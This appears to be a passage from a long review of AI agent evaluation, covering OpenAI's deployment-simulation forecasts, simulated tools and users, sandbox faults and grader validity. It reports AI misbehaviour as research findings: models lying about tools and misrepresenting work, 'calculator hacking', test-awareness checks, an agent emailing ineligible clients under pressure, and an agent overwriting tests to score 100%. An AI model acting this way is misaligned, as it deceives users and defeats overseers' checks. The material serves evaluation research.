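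The 36% figure depends on assumptions that a recorded test does not check. The invented cases below all start from a measured accuracy of 95% per step.

| What is true of the agent | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and every error is fatal | 36% |
| The agent repairs 80% of its errors | 82% |
| Three in five "errors" were acceptable alternatives | 67% |
| It is perfect on half the tasks and 90% accurate per step on the rest | 56% |
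| Its accuracy falls to 92% when it works from its own history | 19% |

If an agent gets each step right with probability p and repairs a share r of its errors, its effective accuracy per step is p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, that is 99%, and the chance of completing 20 steps with no unrepaired error is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. This assumes that a repair undoes all the damage and that the agent has time to make it.

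How often agents repair their mistakes depends partly on the kind of mistake. The agents that Seo and colleagues tested often recovered from invalid calls, but those calls changed nothing in the home and produced an error message.

Bang and colleagues tested harder cases on desktop computers. They took successful runs that gave the same outcome each time they were replayed, pushed them off course partway through, and let the agent act from there. Then they replayed the rest of the original actions. If the task still succeeded and the screen matched, the agent had restored the earlier state.

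Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rarely returned to the earlier state without being told to. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained specifically for computer use, did so less than 1% of the time. Explicitly asking the models to do so raised their success rate by about 18 percentage points on average.

These rates probably understate how many errors an agent can fix, because an agent that has typed into the wrong cell might clear it and carry on without recreating the earlier screen. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that agents will fix most of their errors, especially when no error message appears.

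### Task graphs and semi-online tests

One older adult's request in *ElderBench* was "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." An agent could press the volume control or open the sound settings, but scoring against a single recorded run would count one of these as wrong.

For *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 249 requests from 28 people in China aged 59 to 84. They run 130 of the tasks in live apps and score the other 119 against task graphs made from human demonstrations. A task graph maps screens and the actions that lead from one to another. It can include several routes to the same goal, which reduces unfair failures, but a mistake can still take an agent to a screen outside the graph.

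The 119 offline tasks come from apps for payment, communication, ride-hailing, shopping and travel. The researchers kept them offline because of privacy concerns and because live conditions would be unstable. That is sensible, but it leaves some of the most serious mistakes untested. A wrong tap in a payment app could send money to the wrong person, and the offline score doesn't measure what the agent would do next.

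Qu and colleagues' semi-online test instead changes the history given to the model. When the model's action matches the recording, the test adds the model's own action and reasoning to the history for later steps. Otherwise, it uses the recorded action. Across six models, step accuracy measured this way tracked success in AndroidWorld, a benchmark with working Android apps, more closely than ordinary offline accuracy did. Six models is a small sample, and the test still returns the model to the recorded path after a wrong tap. Qu and colleagues describe the method as an approximation, not a substitute for full online evaluation.

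### Regenerating a reply in a real conversation

OpenAI's deployment simulation also begins with recordings, but it doesn't require the model awaiting release to match them. The tester counts how often the model misbehaves in its regenerated replies, then counts the same behaviour in real use after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the full method and results.

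They sample user messages at random from an older model's conversations and discard everything after each one. The candidate replies, and an automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Fixed grading prompts, run by GPT-5 Thinking, then count each known kind. If X is the candidate and Y the older model, write r(X→Y) for the rate in the simulation and R(X) for the rate once X is in use. The forecast is

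R(X) ≈ r(X→Y).

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It includes only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the main results apply to ordinary chat, some of it with tools such as web search.

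For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about tools. They registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before deployment.

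The table shows five of the 20 categories, chosen to include both good and bad forecasts. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
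| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools, which includes inventing a tool's results, roughly tripled, close to the simulation's prediction. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low. Under a hypothetical OpenAI rule requiring a rate below 10 per 100,000 for release, the model would have passed based on the forecast, even though its actual rate was above the limit.

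Most forecasts were much closer. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases it studied, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

### How much the forecasts add

In its most favourable result, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where a category's real rate changed at least 1.5-fold. OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, which uses conversations that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of 13. These figures combine three releases and cover only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. Across all tracked categories, including deception about tools, the simulation was right in 84% of cases with changes that large.

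For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation correctly predicted all four large changes in disallowed content, and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted two. With smaller changes included, each method was right in seven of nine categories. Before release, a reader cannot know which categories will change a lot, so the 92% overstates how far they can trust any one prediction.

A simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation's predictions were closer than this in 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but they were not better on average by the measure the researchers had registered. They were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The simulation therefore seems more useful for warning of large changes than for improving on the old model's rates in general.

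The simulation's rate estimates were also more accurate than those from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. Williams and colleagues don't treat that result as confirmatory, because they found and corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. This let them split each forecast error into two factors:

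r(5.4→5.2) / R(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / R(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)].

The first factor compares the simulation with real use on conversations from the same model, so it measures faults in the simulated setup. The second measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's. The factors multiply, so a twofold overestimate in one can cancel a twofold underestimate in the other, and an accurate forecast does not prove that both parts were accurate.

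The largest errors came mainly from the setup. With a perfect setup, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they have since addressed.

That is encouraging for similar releases, but it is weaker evidence about a release that changes what people use the model for. If GPT-5.4 had been the first version able to control a heater, few of GPT-5.2's conversations would have contained a heater request. Williams and colleagues likewise caution that their results do not show robustness to a sudden change in what models can do.

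### Rare behaviour and new behaviour

OpenAI does not expect the method, as tested, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, because a sample may not contain such rare cases. If a failure occurs once in 200,000 messages, a sample of 200,000 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one. If it occurs once in ten million, even a sample of a million has less than a 10% chance. Testers still have to look for rare disasters with prompts designed to provoke them.

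New behaviour is easier to find if it is common. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that their audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the audit passed one test, on a fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

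### Whether the model could tell

Real conversations also give a model few clues that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% across six groups of traditional tests. Many of these tests had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py".

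The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for metagaming, or reasoning about how others are overseeing it. They found it in 0.12% of real replies, 0.076% of simulated replies, and 0.84% to 76% of replies in the traditional test groups.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. A new model continues an older model's conversations and might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. The comparison does not rule that out.

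### Tool calls and public conversations

An agent's work is harder to regenerate than ordinary chat because the agent's next action often depends on files or services that have since changed. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 recorded runs by OpenAI employees. They had a language model imitate the tools and gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services.

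Another model then compared real runs with simulated ones. It picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, which is close to guessing. When GPT-5.4 regenerated its own coding runs, its rates of misbehaviour were also similar to those in real use. That comparison tests the setup on a model already in use, which is easier than forecasting how a new model will behave. A new model may take a different path and make tool calls for which the original run has no reply. Even a realistic simulated reply can differ from what the tool would have returned.

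Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's private conversations, so the company also tried making predictions from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These predictions were off by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for those from recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking when tested on WildChat at about the same rate as in deployment.

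The method did much worse on six categories of behaviour linked to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting work as complete. Its errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat's conversations are mostly short, and few involve an agent working through a task. Someone testing a smart-home agent with old public chats would face the same problem, and it would probably be worse.

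### What one new turn cannot show

A turn is everything the model does between two user messages, which may be a single reply in chat or hundreds of tool calls for a coding agent. Regenerating a turn can therefore test a fairly long piece of work, but the situation at the start of the turn still comes from the older model.

Suppose the tester regenerates the reply to the heater request, and the new agent sets a sensible rule. Two days later a resident goes out with a dead phone battery, the rule doesn't run, and the resident complains. The new agent might check the plug and fix the rule, or it might insist that the heater is off. The test can't show which it would do, because no old conversation contains a complaint about a rule that the new agent wrote.

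Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That is good evidence that a single turn is enough to estimate average rates in chat. An agent that runs a home for months is different because its earlier actions determine more of what it faces later.

A rate per turn also doesn't show how many users a problem affects. GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about 0.2% of its replies. If those lies were independent, about 10% of 50-turn conversations would contain at least one. If one lie makes the next more likely, the same number of lies would be concentrated in fewer conversations. A tester can tell these cases apart only by letting the model continue from its own earlier replies.

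## Simulated tools and simulated users

An agent that continues from its own earlier replies will soon make a tool call or ask a question that has no recorded response. The tester then needs a simulated tool and, in many tests, a simulated user. The test result depends on how closely these simulations behave like the real tool and user.

### Mocks, cached replies and invented replies

A mock is code that a tester writes to answer calls in place of the real tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, uses mocks for weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools. The weather mock generates made-up values from the call, so the same call always gets the same reply. Gurram replayed 10,396 logged calls to mocks of this kind, and every reply was identical apart from the dates in some forecasts. But test sessions running at the same time shared one calendar, so one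 agent's meeting could fill a slot that another agent needed.

A mock fails only in the ways its programmer thought of. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), designed with this limit in mind, adds timeouts, rate limits and authorization errors according to a written plan, and a fixed seed reproduces each fault exactly.

A cached reply is a stored copy of a reply the real tool once gave. *Firefly* (2026) keeps an index of recorded calls to real services. If an agent's call means the same as a recorded one, for instance when the only difference is a plural search term, the agent receives the recorded reply. If a small detail differs, such as the file format, a language model adapts the recorded reply. If the call asks for something new, the agent gets an error. In *Firefly*'s evaluation, 78.9% of the replies that reached the agent matched a real one byte for byte.

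Cached replies are realistic, but they cover only the calls that somebody has already tried. An agent that takes a different valid approach may get an error where the real service would have answered, which could cause a false block. Cached replies also don't update over time. If the recorded phone query shows that one resident is home at 8:00, it will return the same answer at 8:30, even if that has changed.

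A language model can instead invent the tool's reply, as in OpenAI's simulations of coding agents. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) includes a prompt for this, which gives the model the tool's specification, the agent's call and the conversation so far. The model must check the call, return a result that fits the current situation, and answer an invalid call with an error the agent can recover from. Real services don't always return such helpful errors, so this last instruction may make the test easier than deployment.

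An invented tool can answer any call, but its answers have to stay consistent. If the agent switches off the heater's plug and checks it 20 calls later, the plug should still be off. To help with this, *SynthTools* (2025) gives the model that simulates the tool a description of the task's current state. When the description doesn't cover a call, the model makes up a realistic response.

### Checking an invented tool

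ToolEmu, a sandbox from 2024, used a language model to simulate tools so that researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without causing damage. Gurram notes that the project checked its automated safety evaluator against human evaluation. Human reviewers can also judge whether a failure in such a sandbox could have happened with real tools, which helps developers decide which failures to take seriously.

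Reviewing the failures doesn't show whether the passes are correct, however. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 sandbox runs, and reviewers find 15 of those failures realistic. If ten of the 80 passing runs would have failed with real tools, the False Clearance Risk is 12.5%, but the reviewers would miss this because they checked only the failures.

*Gecko* (2026) comes closer to checking whether passes are correct. A language-model judge decided whether an agent had completed its tasks, in runs with real tools and in runs with invented tool replies. It recognised 96.7% of the successes with real tools and 91.3% with invented replies, and it wrongly passed 12.5% of the failures in both cases. At the rates for invented replies, about 1.5% of an agent's passes would be wrong if 90% of its runs truly succeeded, and about 24% would be wrong if only 30% did.

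Errors and empty results deserve particular attention. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with real ones after restoring both to the same starting state. A simulator based only on a tool's documentation produced generic error messages instead of the server's own codes and formats. Simulators based on exploring the real tool's behaviour scored about three times as high on two measures of text similarity.

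The grading guide in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a project on language models that simulate environments, allows live data to vary within reason but checks that the simulator handles missing records, empty results and errors correctly. That seems like the right priority. A heater agent can cope with a reading of 19 degrees instead of 20. But if the phone service is down and the simulator returns an empty list instead of an error, the agent may conclude that the house is empty.

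### How small differences add up

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as an agent's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in the real environment. One can put a limit on this gap if the simulated replies are close enough to the real ones.

Suppose the agent, starting state and grader are the same in the simulated and real environments, and a run has at most H tool calls. Suppose also that after any history, the simulator's distribution of replies is within total variation distance e of the real tool's. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of replies under the two distributions. If a real plug service times out on 1% of calls and its mock never does, but they otherwise match, the distance is 0.01.

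For any two such distributions, there is a way to draw a reply from each so that the pair matches with probability at least 1 − e. Now imagine running the agent in both environments side by side, using the same random choices. As long as every reply has matched, the agent has the same history in both and makes the same next call. The chance that all H replies match is at least (1 − e)^H. If they all match, the grader receives the same run twice and returns the same verdict. The pass rates can therefore differ only because of the other runs:

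|p_sim − p_real| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H.

For e = 0.01 and H = 30, the simulated and real success rates can differ by at most 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percentage points. An agent that passes 80% of its simulated runs could succeed in between about 54% and 100% of real ones.

| Difference per reply, e | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 points | 3 points | 10 points |
| 1% | 5 points | 26 points | 63 points |
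| 5% | 23 points | 79 points | 99 points |

This worst case occurs only if the replies differ by the full amount at every step, each difference changes the verdict, and all the changes go in the same direction. That can happen when any timeout ruins the run and the agent otherwise always succeeds. Its success rate over 30 calls is then 100% in simulation but 74% with the real tools. But if the agent recovers from nine timeouts in ten, only one call in a thousand ruins the run, and the real success rate is about 97%.

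In practice, testers rarely know e. The argument requires the limit to hold after every history the agent might reach, including ones that follow its own mistakes, but a typical fidelity check averages over a sample of calls. The distance also counts harmless differences. If each simulated reply carries a timestamp that the real tool couldn't have produced, e equals 1 and the bound is useless. A tester can leave timestamps out of the comparison, but only by assuming that they don't affect the agent. If the grader inspects a database, the simulated database has to match the real one too.

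### When a sandbox fails silently

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of faults in a sandbox that simulates a Hong Kong asset management firm with 415 invented contact records. The agent has to email quarterly updates to existing clients who are professional investors and have agreed to receive marketing. In some runs, a scripted manager presses the agent to reach more people.

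During the pilot, the sandbox returned wrong results in four ways without any error message.

| Fault | What the agent received | How this could mislead a tester |
|---|---|---|
| The search tool did not recognise some query syntax | An empty list, as if nobody matched | A capable agent could fail, or look cautious because it contacted nobody |
| The search tool ignored misspelled field names | The whole database, as if the filter had worked | The agent could email the wrong people by accident and appear to have widened its audience on purpose |
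| Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures | Believable numbers for any client | The agent could not notice that it had looked up the wrong client |
| Records stayed in the order in which a program had created them | The 50 most compliant contacts, even after a broad search | An agent that tried to reach ineligible people could not do so, and would pass |

Voroshilov invalidated six pilot runs and discarded another 45. Voroshilov found the record-order fault by deliberately looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test.

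In the repaired sandbox, the agent contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs when the prompt did not state who was eligible and the manager kept pressing. The fault would have hidden this behavior by putting those people out of the agent's reach. This is one author's account of one sandbox, so it doesn't show how common such faults are. Researchers who don't look for these faults also won't report them.

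Gurram's experiments show that a believable wrong reply can badly mislead an agent. In paired runs of the same tasks, the test software changed one detail of the agent's first call before executing it. For example, it replaced London with Manchester, so the agent received accurate weather for the wrong city. Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the change raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where the altered run's calls all executed without errors, the increase was 44.7 points. Those pairs are a selected group, so this figure does not isolate the effect of receiving no error message, but it suggests that agents often fail to notice a wrong reply when it looks normal.

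### Breaking tools on purpose

If real tools fail and simulated ones don't, a tester can add failures deliberately. Liu and colleagues organise such tests using four concepts from robotics. The observation is what the agent reads, the action is what it can choose to do, the transition is what happens after it acts, and the reward is what counts as a good result.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to 199 tool-calling tasks from five older benchmarks. It alters the tasks in 22 ways, each based on a documented software fault or a published study, and tests 21 models.

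| Part | Possible difference in the heater home | What *AgentRobustBench* changes | Typical drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The resident mistypes "heater" | Adds typing errors, or rephrases requests and tool descriptions | Under 5 points |
| Action | Two apps offer a tool with the same name | Adds duplicate or similar tools | 10–20 points |
| Transition | The plug service times out | Returns an error after the first call | About 30 points |
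| Reward | A tool called "Fast" is really slower | Adds misleading names, descriptions or response times | About 40 points |

The models mostly handled noisy queries. They did much worse with misleading labels, often choosing a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description listed a higher cost. The "reward" heading is a little confusing because these changes affect the information used to choose a tool, not the rule that grades the result. The 40-point drop measures how easily labels mislead the models, so it doesn't show what happens when residents value something the grader ignores.

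OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model in the study, scored 71% on the unaltered tasks. It lost 5 points to observation changes, 16 to action changes, 28 to transition changes and 33 to reward changes, each with a margin of error of about seven points. Larger models were not consistently more robust. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B lost 38 points to runtime errors, while Qwen3-8B lost 29. All the open models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and o4-mini dates from 2025, so these figures may not describe the strongest agents now in use.

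The drops also don't predict how often agents will fail in deployment, because the first call always fails in the transition tests. If a real service failed on 2% of first calls, a 30-point loss in those cases would lower the overall success rate by only 0.6 points. Errors are more likely in longer tasks. At the same 2% rate per call, about 45% of tasks with 30 calls would have at least one error.

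The scoring also treats all runtime errors as temporary. A model gets full credit if it retries with the correct tool and none if it gives up. That makes sense after a timeout, but after a rejected login an agent might do better to stop and tell the user, which this test would count as a failure.

Noisy requests can also reduce performance more than the small observation drop suggests. Liu and colleagues report a study in which users wrote in languages other than English. When requests changed from English to Chinese, the error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often chose the right tool but filled in its parameters in Chinese when the software required English. A simulator that accepted either language would not reveal this problem.

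*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on faults between a tool call and its reply. Its benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks, most of which involve four or more tools. Each task contains one of five types of fault. The researchers made sure that an agent could still reach the right answer, though it might need to retry, use another tool or check one reply against another.

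| Type of fault | Example | Average accuracy of 12 models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The answer has an unexpected unit or sits inside another field | 58% | 73% |
| Specification drift | A parameter has a different name from the one in the documentation | 42% | 52% |
| Execution failure | A valid call times out | 33% | 36% |
| Cross-source conflict | Two tools return inconsistent information | 32% | 35% |
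| Invocation error | Software between the agent and the tool drops part of the call | 26% | 28% |

These figures are accuracies rather than drops in accuracy, and each type of fault appears in different tasks, so some of the variation may come from the tasks. Tian and colleagues measured the drop by running five models on 200 tasks with and without the faults. Accuracy was roughly 35 to 50 points higher without them. ToolBench-X does not test noisy queries.

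After a failure, the agent got either ten more rounds or a brief hint about what was wrong with the tools. The extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while the hint raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.5% with more rounds and 77.5% with a hint. Seo and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-4.1's failed schedules in SimuHome.

A tester who wants to predict how an agent will perform in deployment also needs to know how often each fault occurs. In ToolBench-X, every task includes a fault, and every fault has a workaround. Real services usually work, but some of their failures have no workaround.

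### Asking a language model to play the user

The simplest simulated user is a script. In Voroshilov's test, the simulated manager sends up to six prepared messages and gives stock replies to questions, such as "Whatever you think is best." This keeps the pressure the same in every run, but a real manager might answer the questions.

Most tests that need a full conversation use a language model to play the user. In tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the model receives a customer's goal and talks to the agent. A program then checks the final database and, where the task requires it, the information the agent gave.

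In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested the effect of changing only the simulated customer. They kept OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent and ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four user models.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's average success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

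The scores range over almost nine points, although the agent was the same throughout. With a release threshold of 70%, the agent would pass or fail depending on which simulated customer was used.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. They used 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was its success rate over five earlier runs with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, so a 60% task had succeeded in three of the five. Each participant chatted with the agent on four tasks. Most of the nine groups, defined by country, dialect and age, had about 40 people.

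Because the tasks were spread evenly over the six levels, the simulated success rate was 50% by design. With American participants it was a similar 45.2%, but this average combines errors in both directions. On tasks where every simulated run had failed, the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

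To keep such errors from cancelling out, the study uses a calibration error,

ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For the American participants, it was 15.1 points.

Part of this may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task on which the agent succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, so some of the "0%" tasks would probably have scored higher if rerun with the same simulator. Task selection cannot easily explain the drop to 39% on the 60% tasks. The average over all retail tasks was 67.8%, so a rerun would more likely have raised those scores than lowered them. The evidence that simulated customers made some tasks too easy is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made the hardest ones harder.

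The gap also differed between groups of customers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 of the Black speakers were in that age range. The overall difference remained after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because the groups differed in both race and dialect, the study cannot fully separate the effects of each. Differences between the countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

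Simulated customers were polite in 39.2% of their turns, about twice as often as people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with human customers. The human customers caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, for example through a misunderstanding. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might spend too much time on the agent's tool calls and too little on helping confused customers.

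Using several graders would not solve this, because graders can agree completely about a conversation that does not represent real users (Caban, 2026, *Measurement Without Validity*).

### A larger comparison and attempts at repair

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) carried out a larger study at about the same time, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. It used a different agent, GPT-5.2, and included airline tasks as well as retail ones, so it is not a replication. In all, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer on 165 tasks.

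The agent succeeded with people 63.6% of the time. With most general-purpose simulators it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time. These simulators tended to supply more information at once, while a person might start with "Hi, I need help with a return." Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the models' difficulty following role-playing instructions, not to greater realism.

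People also differ from one another. Three separate groups completed all the tasks, and the calibration error between groups was 8.1 points. The error was 9.6 points with GPT-4o as the customer and 17.2 with the newer GPT-5.1. Even a perfect simulator would not score zero against a limited sample of people, which matters when interpreting the 15.1 points in the earlier study. The figures also show that a newer model isn't necessarily a better simulated customer.

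Both teams tried to fix their simulators with better prompts. Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to be polite only once or twice in a conversation. Calibration improved by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but it worsened by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. The change also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level. They also tried giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city from each country. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria.

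Zhou and colleagues wrote a more detailed prompt based on the differences they had found and tried it on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini. Some of the simulator's behaviors became more human, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. They call this a small initial experiment and do not rule out that prompting could work. They leave another possibility, training on a separate collection of human conversations, to future work.

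For now, they recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking of agents holds. The people in both studies played roles from written instructions, so their results also may not match those of customers with a real order to return. A test of a smart-home agent would have the same weakness if participants read their requests from a card, because the card would already specify which heater they meant.

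## How graders turn a run into a pass

Even when the tools and customers are lifelike, a tester has to decide which finished runs pass. Most agent tests use one or more of five kinds of grader. The table shows how each one grades the heater request.

| Grader | What it checks | A bad run it could pass | A good run it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of tool calls | The agent's calls against an answer key | The call is correct, but the plug never receives it | The agent switches off the plug itself instead of creating a rule |
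| Final-state comparison | Selected settings at the end | The heater is off, but so is the freezer, which nobody thought to check | The agent reaches an acceptable result that the tester did not list |
| Comparison of all changes | Every stored difference between start and end | The agent turns the freezer off for an hour and then on again | The agent also saves a harmless note about the household |
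| Unit tests | How the agent's code behaves in chosen cases | The rule works for two residents but not for a guest, and no test includes a guest | The rule works, but a test expects it to have a particular name |
| Model as judge | The trace or reply, against written instructions | The agent convincingly reports work it never did | The agent does the work but describes it badly |

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for trusting a pass. A benchmark has outcome validity if a pass means the agent completed the task. It has task validity if completing the task takes the ability the benchmark claims to measure. They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven of the ten had faults in outcome validity, and seven had faults in task validity.

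Faults in a benchmark can raise or lower scores. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could replace the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without solving any tasks. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

### The final database check in tau-bench

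Tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Seshadri and colleagues used, checks the final state of the database and searches the agent's messages for specified text. In an example from *τ-bench* (2024), a customer wants to return something to an online shop.

Before any agent attempts the task, the tester writes down the correct change to the database. Here, the change is the return of item 2366567022 from order #W2890441, refunded to a particular credit card. The tester also lists any text the agent's messages must contain, in this case "54.04" and "41.64".

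The agent can read or change the database only through tools. It may look up any number of records, and the conversation may take any course. The run passes if the listed return is the only change the agent made and both numbers appear in its messages to the customer.

In tau-bench, an agent fails if it refunds the wrong card. It also fails if it makes the correct return but cancels another order, because the cancellation is a second change. Pysklo and colleagues claim that tau-bench doesn't check for unrelated changes, but this conflicts with the benchmark's rule that the listed change must be the only one.

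The text search is a much weaker check. An agent that gave the customer both amounts but mixed up what they referred to would pass. So would one that wrote "The amount is not 54.04", as long as the other amount appeared somewhere. Zhu and colleagues found that 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks require text copied exactly from the database, so an agent could pass those tasks by sending the customer the entire database.

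### Passing by doing nothing

Tau-bench deliberately includes some impossible requests, such as a customer asking to change a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that returns only empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so the grader passes it on these tasks.

Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35%. The do-nothing agent can't look up a booking or interpret the ticket rules, so its passes are a failure of task validity. Only 6% of the retail tasks are impossible requests, so the retail results of Seshadri and colleagues are much less vulnerable to this fault.

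The free passes also make other agents' scores hard to interpret. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 airline tasks, 38 of which are impossible. It could have completed as few as 12 of the 62 possible tasks (19%), if it handled every impossible one correctly, or as many as 50 (81%), if it got every impossible one wrong. The GPT-4o agent could have scored its 35% without completing any possible task.

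Testers can avoid this by reporting possible and impossible tasks separately, as SimuHome does, and by publishing the do-nothing agent's score beside the others. They could also require the agent to explain its refusal, although a person or a program then has to judge the explanation.

These figures apply to the original tau-bench, so the 38% figure should not be applied to its successor, τ²-bench (2025). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a project that runs many agents through the same set of benchmarks, reports that τ²-bench addresses several of the known problems with the original's tasks and scoring. The project itself still used the original.

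### Accounting for every change

Agent-Diff, by Pysklo and colleagues, compares office-software records before and after a run. Each task lists the required changes, which the researchers call assertions. In one task, the agent must delete a misfiled document and tag the correctly filed copy, with a separate assertion for each change.

The grader then looks for changes that no assertion explains. It ignores a few fields that the researchers have reviewed by hand, such as the time of the last update. Any other unexplained change sets the task's score to zero, even if the agent did everything else correctly. An agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions but deletes an unrelated file gets 0 out of 10.

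Without such a deletion, the same agent gets 8 out of 10 but still doesn't pass the task. The choice of measure can change which agent ranks higher. When the models had no documentation for the software, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.9 on the assertion-based measure and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 73.8, but Gemini completed 67% of the tasks and Grok only 52%. A heater rule with the right devices but the wrong day may earn partial credit, but it is of little use to the resident.

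Comparing the database before and after a run doesn't show what happened in between. If an agent moves a meeting three times before finding the right hour, the comparison shows one changed event, though the guests may have received three notices. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as irrelevant because the agent can't see them, which is reasonable for a test of whether the agent can use the software. But a company deciding whether to give the agent access to its calendar would probably care about the extra notices.

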